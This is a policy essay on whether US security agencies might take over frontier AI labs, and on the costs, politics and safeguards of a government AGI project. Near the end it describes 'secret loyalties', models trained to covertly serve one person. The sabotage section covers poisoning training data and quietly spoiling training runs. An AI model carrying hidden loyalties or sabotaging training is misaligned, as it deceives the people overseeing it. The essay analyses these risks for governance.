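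Retaliation makes it harder to interpret these restrictions carefully. China and the United States each describe their own as protection and the other's as aggression. Five days after proposing its own export controls, China's Commerce Ministry said it firmly opposed American sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

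Forecasts for the two countries therefore can't be independent. Suppose each government has a 10% chance of taking over its labs by 2030 on its own initiative. If neither reacts to the other, the chance of both takeovers is 1%. If each has a 50% chance of following the other, the chance of both rises to 10%, while each country's chance of a takeover rises only to 14.5%. These figures could be higher if either government might act because it wrongly believes the other has taken over its labs.

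Beijing also has an incentive not to put its labs under the army. Every time Washington suspends an American model, foreign companies have another reason to switch to Chinese models that they can download and keep. Beijing would lose much of that advantage under military control, because customers in Jakarta or São Paulo would then have the same doubts about DeepSeek that they now have about Anthropic.

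## Reasons to expect that security agencies will not take over

The US government also has reasons to leave the country's AI companies alone. Seizing a lab would be expensive and might drive away the people who make it valuable, and officials can already get much of what they want without doing so. Most of these are reasons for the state not to own or run a lab, and fewer of them apply to the takeover that forecasters have in mind, in which an agency such as the NSA makes the key decisions about models while shareholders still own the company.

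### What officials can get without running a lab

Security agencies want to know what a lab's models can do, use those models, keep them from rivals and stop dangerous releases. In 2026 the US government achieved some of each aim without owning a lab. The NSA took the lead in measuring models' hacking ability and used Mythos, the Commerce Department cut off foreign users in one evening, and labs reportedly paused cryptography research at the NSA's request. If the government took over Larkfield, it would gain little beyond this, and it would also have to serve the company's law-firm customers, handle its lawsuits and take the blame for its failures. Cheng and colleagues' *Soft Nationalization* concludes that combinations of milder measures would meet the government's security needs in nearly every scenario.

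But these powers work best on models a company wants to sell. Suppose Larkfield trains a model that does AI research better than its own staff, and keeps it in-house. There is no release to block and no product for the Pentagon to buy, and Larkfield can decline to give testers early access. If the model speeds up Larkfield's research tenfold, the most important decision is what to research next, and Larkfield still makes it alone.

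Whether partial control is enough depends on what officials in Washington come to believe about AI. Those who expect superintelligence would find this gap intolerable. So far, though, officials have mostly treated AI as a cybersecurity problem, and those who think of it mainly as a better hacking tool would hardly notice the gap.

### Why a lab is harder to run than a steel mill

If Truman had kept the steel mills in 1952, the same workers could have gone on making the same steel. jhallard, the former frontier-lab engineer, grants that an AI lab, like a mill, needs land, buildings and enormous amounts of power, and turns raw material into something the rest of the economy relies on. But AI researchers don't have an established process to follow as steelmakers do, and they have to aim higher whenever a competitor improves. They choose the settings for an expensive training run partly by guesswork.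 Some experiments succeed for reasons nobody can explain, and it can take a long investigation to find out why a run disappointed.

Much of a lab's knowledge is in its employees' heads, so officials can't seize it along with the servers. jhallard estimates that a researcher at the 99th percentile might earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th. The government can't bid for such people directly, because ordinary civil-service pay stops at a little under $200,000 a year, while Meta has offered researchers tens of millions of dollars. Meta still had not caught up with the leading American labs by early 2026, which suggests that hiring top researchers isn't enough if they don't work well together.

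Officials would also struggle to keep researchers. California law lets them leave for a competitor, and many of the most important ones are already rich enough to quit on principle. Senior employees left OpenAI over disagreements about safety and founded Anthropic. Requirements for security clearances would exclude other researchers, since the labs employ many people on visas.

jhallard describes how coercion could ruin a lab. The government forces the company to strip the refusals out of its model. Employees stop working late and start documenting everything to protect themselves. Three or four senior researchers leave within about a month, and their teams have to reorganize. Investors begin to fear that the state will requisition what they paid for, so the company struggles to raise money for computing power it has already ordered. The government guarantees its loans in return for board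 seats, and ends up in control of a lab that has fallen behind its competitors.

Events in 2026 contradict the financial part of jhallard's scenario. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February, and a Commerce Department order took its newest models offline in June. Investors still bought Anthropic shares in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Political risk alone evidently doesn't stop a lab from raising money. But neither measure made Anthropic's researchers build something they objected to, which is the trigger for departures in the scenario, so that part remains untested.

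The government solved the pay problem for weapons long ago by letting contractors do the hiring. Engineers who design fighter jets work for Lockheed Martin, and the scientists at wartime Los Alamos worked for the University of California. A secret AI project could likewise let researchers stay employed by Larkfield and keep their shares. In *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, Dubach expects AI labs to come to depend on government contracts as Lockheed did, but faster. Lockheed took about 50 years to reach the point where 92.5% of its revenue came from government contracts.

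The Pentagon's AI budget has become small relative to Anthropic's revenue, which points away from a takeover. By Dubach's figures, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, nearly as much as Anthropic's annualized revenue of $14 billion that February. By October, Anthropic's revenue had reached $81 billion a year, about six times the Pentagon's request, even though the company was blacklisted. AI researchers can also move easily to a competitor, whereas an engineer who leaves Lockheed has few other places to design a stealth fighter.

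A better answer to the talent argument, which jhallard concedes, is that the labs are automating their own researchers. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable people stops functioning when officials pressure it, but one with 15 executives and largely automated research would look much like a defense contractor, and governments know how to pressure executives. On this view, officials could wait until the staff no longer mattered, which jhallard considers perhaps the most likely outcome in the long run.

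Lab staff may soon lose their leverage. Aschenbrenner estimated in his November 2026 letter to investors that OpenAI's agents do about eight days of work for every human working day. But that figure measures the amount of work, not the judgment of the few people who decide what is worth trying. jhallard thinks the last 50 people in a lab might keep their leverage indefinitely.

Automation would also make the weights more valuable to seize. If a model can do most of a researcher's job, an agency that copies the weights also gets much of the staff's skill. Unlike the staff, the model can't resign, though it could refuse the work if it had been trained to. Even so, the talent argument was stronger when Aschenbrenner published in 2024 than it will be in 2028, when he expects The Project to be under way.

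### The cost of owning the frontier

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $36 billion in 2026 dollars, according to We Are The Mighty's *This WWII aviation program was more expensive than the Manhattan Project*. Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* gives $30 billion to $50 billion, depending on the conversion method.

Technology companies now spend far more than that every year. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, lists planned capital spending for 2026 of $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. Together that makes:

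220 + 205 + 170 + 145 = $740 billion

Two of the figures are upper limits, so the true total may be lower. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts the total at more than $720 billion. Some of the money goes to other things, such as Amazon's warehouses.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1,072.7 billion for fiscal 2027. The bill is not yet law, and it leaves out nuclear weapons and military construction, which Congress funds separately. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* lists $203 billion for research and testing and $285.6 billion for buying weapons.

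The table compares these sums in billions of dollars. It uses $1.5 trillion as Anthropic's market value and, for OpenAI, the $1.25 trillion valuation that EconoTimes said the company was seeking after lowering its target.

| Comparison | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The four companies' spending and the Manhattan Project | 740 ÷ 36 | About 21 times as much |
| The four companies' spending and the defense bill | 740 ÷ 1,072.7 | 69% |
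| The four companies' spending and military research plus procurement | 740 ÷ (203 + 285.6) | 1.5 times as much |
| The value of Anthropic and OpenAI and the Manhattan Project | (1,500 + 1,250) ÷ 36 | About 76 times as much |
| The value of Anthropic and OpenAI and the defense bill | (1,500 + 1,250) ÷ 1,072.7 | About 2.6 years of funding |

Adjusting only for inflation understates the Manhattan Project's relative size, because the American economy was much smaller in the 1940s. At its peak, the project took 0.4% of GDP. The Senate committee puts its bill at 3.22% of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $33.3 trillion. The four companies' $740 billion is 2.2% of that, still more than five times the Manhattan Project's peak share.

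To own frontier AI, the government would have to buy the companies, since the Constitution requires it to pay for what it takes, and then keep spending $740 billion a year on data centers. Congress is having trouble funding much smaller sums. The administration asked for $1.5 trillion for defense in fiscal 2027, but Rainey (2026), in *Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget Request*, relays a report that officials were working on a plan closer to $1.1 trillion. Beinart (2026), in *Coons*, reports that in late November Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense spending panel, expected the total to end up nearer $1 trillion. If an extra $400 billion for missiles and ships is too much for Congress, it is unlikely to fund the data centers.

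This is a strong case against buying the labs, but it barely applies to controlling them, which can cost very little. The June order to Anthropic took one letter. Under a priority order, the Pentagon would pay only for the computing power it used, on machines that investors had already bought.

The labs could also become cheaper. The market briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion in November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic is now a public company worth more than $1 trillion*), so its price can move by hundreds of billions of dollars in days. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, describes OpenAI as stuck in a "down-round trap" (a down round is a sale of shares at a lower valuation than the last one). According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, four of the five biggest spenders, a group that includes SpaceX, spent more on capital investment in the third quarter than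 their operations brought in.

A collapse would make state ownership of AI companies more likely, but the NSA would have no obvious part in it. Schneier and Sanders propose public ownership for that situation. They argue that a new model may earn good money for only a few months before a better one replaces it, which is a weak basis for such enormous investments. A rescue would probably go through the Treasury, as General Motors' did, and it might not involve ownership at all. Lockheed survived its 1971 crisis with a government loan guarantee.

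### A product with more than a billion users

A government takeover of frontier AI could disrupt the many people and businesses that already use it. The Army could keep plutonium secret in 1945 without interrupting anyone's work, because no hospital or bank relied on it. By contrast, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and many companies, including many outside the United States, have built frontier models into their products. When the Commerce Department tried to cut off only foreigners in June, Americans lost access to the models too.

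Knowledge of how to build frontier AI is also harder to monopolize than knowledge of how to build atomic bombs. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years. According to Schneier and Sanders, open Chinese models may be only a few months behind the leading American labs, and people can run the large ones on their own servers and the small ones on a laptop. An agency that took exclusive control of the best American model might be the only one with its abilities for less than a year. Restricting the model would also push foreign customers toward Chinese ones, according to The Cairo Review essay.

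An agency could, however, leave today's models on sale and control the next one before anybody depends on it, so it wouldn't have to take anything away from a billion people. When Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April, its ordinary customers continued using the models they already had. The government has long treated satellites this way. Private companies sell detailed photographs of the Earth, while the intelligence agencies keep their own satellites' abilities secret.

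A lead of a few months may also be very useful to an agency that wants to break into a rival's networks before the rival fixes their weaknesses. The wide commercial use of AI makes it very hard for agencies to take control of the technology as a whole, but it does much less to stop them from taking over a lab's newest unreleased model, which is the one they want most.

### Political resistance

AI companies have money and political access. Quartz reported that the industry planned to spend at least $265 million on the 2026 midterm elections through super PACs, which can raise unlimited sums. President Trump told foreign leaders on November 19 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported, and his June order had already disclaimed any power to require licenses.

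State ownership of AI companies has little support in either party. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, proposed that the government take half of their stock. A public fund would hold the shares and pay Americans a dividend, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). The bill's definition of AI companies also covers data centers and advanced robotics. Chalfant (2026), in *Sanders follows Trump toward government stakes in private firms*, reported that the idea was "landing poorly with lawmakers in both parties".

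David Sacks, the Trump adviser, dismissed Sanders' proposal for government equity as a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes even minority government stakes. It argues that officials who co-owned AI systems would end up deciding which companies deserve support and which technical approaches get developed, and that competition is a better way to make those choices.

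The agencies are also divided. The Pentagon was expelling Anthropic while the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was installing Anthropic's Mythos model, and spy agencies quarreled with the Commerce Department over who should test new models. Congress is divided too, which makes it unlikely to create a trillion-dollar AGI project. Republicans couldn't agree on their own president's defense request. Democrats then made what The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) called "massive gains" in the November midterms, which made investors fear closer scrutiny of AI, particularly of data center construction.

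Trump's record supports skeptics of a takeover less than his speeches do. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimates that the White House holds shares or similar rights in 20 private companies, according to Fortune (2026), which notes that the figure is contested. Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026) reports that Trump told defense contractors to stop buying back stock and to limit their chief executives' pay. Ten days after he signed the order that disclaimed licensing, his administration forced Anthropic's best models offline. Trump seems to object to general rules much more than to government power over particular companies.

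Division in Congress makes it hard to fund a new institution such as The Project, but also hard to pass a law that stops a president from issuing orders under his existing powers. And fear can overcome political resistance quickly, as it did with Covid in 2020.

### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department already runs an AI program that Trump has compared to the Manhattan Project, and it depends on companies' cooperation. His Genesis Mission order of November 2025 told the department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models that could help design experiments and test hypotheses. The next month the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Companies contribute models, chips and cloud services, and the laboratories contribute data, machines and scientists that the companies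 lack.

The order treats the companies as partners. It calls for protecting trade secrets and for clear policies on who owns and may license the resulting inventions. It does not require the companies to merge, and they still compete for customers. Skeptics see this as good evidence that a president can want a major national AI effort without wanting to take over the industry.

The Genesis Mission is meant to speed up research in fields such as fusion and materials, whereas The Project would build AGI. The mission's success therefore wouldn't satisfy an official who thought superintelligence was about to decide the balance of power. The program could still make a secret AGI project easier to start if a later president wanted one, probably under a civilian department. The Energy Department would already have guarded sites, cleared scientists and working relationships with the leading AI companies,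 and some of the participating laboratories also design nuclear weapons.

### Ownership and control

Suppose Congress required the NSA's approval before Larkfield could release a covered frontier model. Investors would keep their shares and Larkfield would still choose its own research, but the NSA would have taken over the decision that matters most to the public. The table compares how well each argument supports the prediction that the government won't buy Larkfield and the prediction that the NSA won't get this veto.

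| Argument | Against state ownership | Against an NSA veto |
|---|---|---|
| Partial control is enough | Strong | None, because a veto is partial control |
| The government can't hire or keep the researchers | Strong today, weaker as AI does more research | Weak, because the NSA would need only testers |
| Buying and running a lab costs too much | Strong unless share prices collapse | Very weak, because the veto would cost the government little |
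| AI has spread too widely to enclose | Strong | Moderate, because Chinese models would remain available |
| Politics stands in the way | Strong for now | Strong for now |

The researchers might still object to a veto, and some might leave if the NSA blocked a model they had spent a year building, or if the NSA's approval came to depend on whether Larkfield did military work. That is a much smaller risk than the exodus jhallard describes, because the researchers would keep their colleagues, their pay and their choice of what to build.

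The cost and talent arguments are somewhat stronger if officials also want to direct research. A classified project needs willing researchers and a great deal of computing power, and the government would have to pay for both. But Aschenbrenner never said that the government would need to own the companies, so critics who show that it can't afford to buy OpenAI haven't disproved his forecast.

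## Whether a takeover would be desirable

Most of the debate over whether the state should take charge of frontier AI is about a single government-led project. Such a project would be a much bigger step than giving the NSA a veto over releases, because a veto would leave several companies competing. Some reasons for government control apply to both, but the main worry about a single project, that nobody would be left to check it, applies much less to a veto.

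### The case for government control

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be the most powerful military weapon, at least at first, and thinks an elected government should command it. In Situational Awareness, he warns that the head of a private lab could use it to overthrow the government, and wouldn't need employees' help because AI would be doing most of their work. He trusts the laws, courts and generals that have kept the US military from seizing power. He writes that the labs' own arrangements for restraining their leaders "collapsed the first time they were tested". He seems to mean OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

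*America's Superintelligence Project* recommends controls modeled on the nuclear chain of command so that no single person or group can use superintelligence unchecked. The American version of that chain doesn't meet this goal, because the president can order a nuclear launch alone (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). Some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree. Gibbons sees a similar danger in the head of an AI company deciding alone to release a model that others could misuse. Handing that decision to the president would make it answerable to voters but would still leave it with one person.

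Generals can refuse an illegal order, but if obedient AI systems did much of the military's work, a president would need far fewer people to cooperate. Courts and Congress can supervise a civilian regulator at least as well as they can supervise the Pentagon, so Aschenbrenner's argument supports public authority over AI more than it supports control by a security agency.

Foreign spies give the government a more specific reason to step in. RAND grades the security of AI labs on five levels. A lab at the third level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but only the fourth or fifth would secure it against a state. No company had reached the third level in September 2024, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The leading labs still worry about security. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails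 in new essay*, reports that in November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend.

Guarding a lab doesn't require directing its research, and security agencies lose secrets too. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA, and attackers used one of them in the WannaCry ransomware attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

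A single project would also end the race among American companies. Competition can put cautious companies at a disadvantage, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful rival was getting ahead. A government project could set one standard for when to stop, without the risk that the least careful company would gain by ignoring it.

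Competition can also spread good practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says he asks new employees who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in saying this, and such pressure works best for practices that put a company at little disadvantage. He calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so even a company that wants to slow down can't slow down much on its own. But a regulator could make every company wait equally long without merging them.

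Finally, Aschenbrenner argues that a merged project could use some of its lead to work on safety. Suppose Larkfield is one month ahead of its nearest American rival and six months ahead of the best Chinese lab. If it stops for three months to study a worrying test result, it falls behind that rival. A merged American project could stop for the same three months and still be three months ahead of the best Chinese lab.

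Officials might not stop developing AI if it became dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of more than 10% of losing control of the technology if the alternative was falling behind a rival. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere. Aschenbrenner prefers a government project because he thinks leaving such decisions to startups is worse, but he isn't confident that the project would handle them competently.

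### One Western project or several

The most careful comparison is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes as a rough research note. Forethought thinks centralizing Western AGI development would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but is very uncertain. It is more confident that nobody should feel sure centralizing would be good.

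Forethought expects a single project to reduce racing among Western developers, though perhaps only a little, since teams inside the project could still compete and regulation could restrain companies that stayed separate. Pooling every Western chip might lengthen the American lead over China, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might shorten it. China might merge its own labs in response, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. If a merger in the Larkfield example led China to narrow the gap to two months, the project would no longer have three months to spend on safety. Pausing might also be politically harder for a project that the government had set up to beat China.

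A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them, but it would also be a more valuable target, and attackers might start earlier. A very large project could have more weak points than several small ones, because every employee and building adds some. Forethought concludes that the model weights would be harder to steal but that China would put more effort into stealing them. Centralizing would therefore probably do more to keep the weights from terrorists and weaker states than from China.

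Its main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. The project would control more resources than any one competitor does now, and no rivals would remain with both the expertise and the incentive to expose its abuses. It would also face less pressure to sell its best models, so everyone outside it would have weaker AI. It would probably work more closely with the government than several companies could, because the president and senior officials have limited time to deal with each company.

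Forethought warns of "secret loyalties", where someone trains a model to serve a particular person while it appears to serve everybody. Suppose an official persuades a few engineers at Larkfield to do this. A competitor's engineers might notice odd behavior when testing Larkfield's model, and would be eager to announce it. If Larkfield were the only project, the people best able to find the hidden loyalty would work for the organization that put it there.

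Forethought considers ways to design a safer project. For example, many companies could adapt and sell its models in competition with each other, and Congress could bar it from lobbying or investing in media companies. But a government can repeal such rules, and a very powerful project might ignore them. Rival companies have a reason to watch each other even without such rules, because they stay in business by winning each other's customers.

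Forethought's conclusion could reverse if good enough security were possible for one project but not for several, or if regulation failed to restrain the companies. It also depends on the chance of an AI catastrophe from misalignment, where systems pursue goals their makers didn't intend. Forethought puts that chance below 10%. People who think it is much higher have a stronger reason to want one project, because each additional project is another chance for somebody to build a system that nobody can control. If five projects each had an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. This overstates the difference between one project and five, because labs use similar methods and would often succeed or fail together.

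### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Wang argue that a state that tries to monopolize superintelligence will provoke its rivals into sabotaging the project. If the United States started such a project, it might lose control of the AI, which would endanger everybody, or it might keep control and be able to dictate terms to China. Either prospect would give China a reason to stop the project before it finishes.

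China would also have many ways to stop an American Manhattan Project for AI. Spies could identify the important people and machines, and then insiders could tamper with the training data or hackers could quietly spoil a training run so that the model performed worse than expected. If that failed, China could openly attack the cooling systems or power plants that data centers rely on and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and it would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers. They describe the project as a desert compound that satellites could easily find and that would have to employ many Chinese citizens.

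*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff in which no country would make an outright bid for AI dominance, because each would expect the others to disable its project. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It recommends that governments strengthen this deterrent while keeping advanced chips from terrorists and competing economically. The paper objects to a project that seeks a monopoly, but not to security agencies being involved in AI, and its plan still gives spies and military hackers a great deal to do.

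Barnett and Scher accept that the world may be heading toward a standoff of this kind, but point out that it would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and sabotage it. Seeing what a rival is doing may be hard. Radar can detect a missile launch within minutes, but a breakthrough in training AI might be a short piece of code running in the same data centers that serve law firms and schools. A government that couldn't tell how far its rival had got might attack a harmless project or wait until it was too late.

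Past sabotage has also delayed determined states more reliably than it has stopped them. Barnett and Scher's examples include American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's program, but North Korea still has nuclear weapons.

Keeping the labs private wouldn't remove the danger of sabotage. If Larkfield, with no government role, came within months of building superintelligence, Beijing would still face the same two bad outcomes. A government project is more provocative mainly because it reveals the state's intentions and would probably pool the country's chips. The sabotage argument is therefore strongest against a declared race for dominance, and much weaker against an agency that only blocks dangerous releases.

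### Whether the forecast helps cause a takeover

Some critics object to the forecast itself, because hearing repeatedly that a government project is inevitable may be part of what leads officials to start one. Critics who draw on securitization theory make this charge against Aschenbrenner in detail. They rely on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied ten cases of threats to all of humanity, including nuclear weapons, the hole in the ozone layer and AI. He found that governments did best when they accepted that everyone faced the same danger, but competed and often made the danger worse when they treated it as a question of national survival. For instance, early proposals to put atomic energy under international control gave way to an arms race.

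Aschenbrenner most fears that China will steal an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion. His critics think this emphasis encourages readers to favor competition. Once officials believe the nation's survival depends on being first, they will see a pause as surrender and may race even against a weak competitor.

Sears's cases don't show that the way people described the threats caused the results. American officials in the 1940s had reasons to fear the Soviet Union that didn't come from any essay. The ozone layer was also an easier problem, because manufacturers could replace the chemicals that damaged it and no army needed them.

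Some officials have adopted the comparison with the bomb. Gibbons notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. But the officials behind the June 2026 order to Anthropic were responding to fears about hacking and Chinese access, and they lifted the order within three weeks. If Aschenbrenner's essays had persuaded them that a government project was the only sane option, they didn't act on that view.

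Gibbons also explains how nuclear comparisons can mislead officials about the danger from AI. A nuclear weapon does its harm as soon as someone launches it, whereas an AI model usually does harm after its release, when some of its many users misuse it. Nuclear policy has no equivalent of releasing a useful tool to the public. Officials who copied nuclear command procedures might focus too much on who gives the final order and too little on the safeguards and software fixes that protect people after a release.

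Forecasters can reply that officials might seize a lab in a panic whether or not anyone predicts it, and that people should design safeguards beforehand. That is a good reason to plan for a government project, but planning doesn't require telling officials that one is inevitable. Hastings-Woodhouse, for example, plans for one without telling them that.

### Who could block a model under other plans

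Amodei prefers mandatory regulation to either a takeover or the current voluntary system. His November plan would require frontier companies to assess their models' risks, let outsiders test and audit them, and host evaluators with access much like an employee's. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would slow any intelligence explosion. Whether the plan amounted to a takeover would depend on whether Congress gave the power to block training to a civilian or a security agency.

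For now Anthropic is trying a wait of only 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He optimistically supposes that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to become extremely dangerous. The waits would then total 84 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time, but each extra week would put Anthropic at a greater disadvantage if its competitors didn't wait too.

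In October, Politico published the draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would make blocking a model much harder. A block would require a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the labs could pay, would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a danger to the Commerce Department.

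The department would then have to persuade a federal judge to block the model. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a block might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the bill doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Evaluators would need no license, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audit.

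This procedure is almost the reverse of the June order, which Anthropic could contest only afterward. The bypass that prompted that order probably wouldn't have met the bill's threshold because, by Anthropic's account, weaker models could do the same. Hashim sees the bill as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself from a "capricious executive branch". Wanting that protection is understandable after the year Anthropic had, but a judge who needs weeks to weigh the evidence may be too slow if a model is already spreading.

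The bill would also override several state laws on frontier AI. Anthropic has said it will revise this part. Amodei argues in his November essay that federal law should instead mostly set a minimum and let states go further.

In March 2025, OpenAI proposed a lighter federal role, a voluntary partnership with the government that would protect labs from state rules. Developers would have kept the final decision on release.

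*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes giving governments more power. National regulators could eventually approve large training runs in advance and decide whether risky models may be sold. An international agency would check the national regulatory systems, and countries without an approved system couldn't import the best chips. The United States, its allies and the companies would also train frontier models together. Once that partnership absorbed the private labs, however, the regulators would be judging their own governments' project.

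Including other countries could make an American-led project less threatening to them. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines versions in which several governments build AGI together. Forethought has discussed modeling such a project on Intelsat, the American-led consortium that ran communications satellites, which would mean treating AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon. Including other countries would only partly solve the problem of concentrated power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build AGI might gradually become a world government in practice, even if nobody planned it.

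Schneier and Sanders propose public ownership, under which the managers of a national laboratory would presumably decide on model releases. That would put civilians in charge, but Congress would have to keep the research from shifting toward military work, which often has the most reliable funding.

| Plan | Who could block a model |
|---|---|
| Amodei's November plan | The government |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
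| OpenAI's 2025 proposal | The developer |
| Allied public-private project | National regulators |
| Public ownership | Probably the laboratory's managers, answering to Congress |
| Aschenbrenner's Project | The government officials in charge of it |

Only Aschenbrenner's plan clearly makes frontier AI a national-security project.

### Safety features for a central project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes safeguards in case the government builds AGI itself. Any technical employee who saw signs of extreme danger could have a training run stopped at once by telling a designated colleague. That colleague would stay away from the model so that it couldn't manipulate them. Extending the halt would require approval from increasingly senior people. Similarly, any worker in Toyota's factories who suspects a defect can pull a cord to halt the production line. The president could also order a training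 run stopped.

A civilian board of experts on AI risk would have to approve each larger training run and each new use of a model inside the project. Staff would first have to show that the step was safe, and the most dangerous steps would need more than a simple majority. Hastings-Woodhouse takes the board that oversees safety at American nuclear-weapons facilities as one model for appointments. The president nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Because the Energy Department can reject that board's advice, she wants Congress to make the AI board's decisions binding.

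Warnings would have to reach the board quickly. Her model is CRITIC, a system begun in 1959 for sending urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Employees with less urgent concerns could object anonymously through a representative. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe before each major step, so that the people who wanted to go ahead would not judge the risk themselves.

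Other staff would prepare for a foreign attack, theft of the weights or an insider's attempt to seize power. A national laboratory would also develop ways to check whether countries were keeping to an agreement to limit AI, so that the United States could stop racing if it found that nobody could build AGI safely.

| Objection to a central project | Proposed safeguard | How well it answers the objection |
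|---|---|---|
| Officials would ignore danger in order to stay ahead | Pause rules and a binding board vote | Well, if the board stays independent |
| Secrecy would hide mistakes | Anonymous dissent, whistleblower protection and a special inspector general | Partly, because few outsiders could check |
| Rivals would sabotage the project or start their own | Diplomatic planning and ways to verify an agreement | Only if the rivals also agree to limits |
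| The project would be slow and bureaucratic | None | Not at all, and more approvals would slow it further |
| Nobody could check the project's power | Board, audits and plans for an internal power grab | Poorly |

The board's limited powers explain the last row. Hastings-Woodhouse restricts it to technical safety, partly to keep it from becoming too powerful. It could stop the project from training a model that might escape human control, but it would have no authority to stop a president from using a perfectly obedient model against political opponents. She leaves the wider problem of concentrated power for others to solve.

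Forethought suggests that the government could reduce this risk by limiting the project to training models and testing their safety. The project would also have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Those companies would employ engineers who could find a secret loyalty in a model. But they would depend on the project for every new model, and officials with something to hide could stop sending them.
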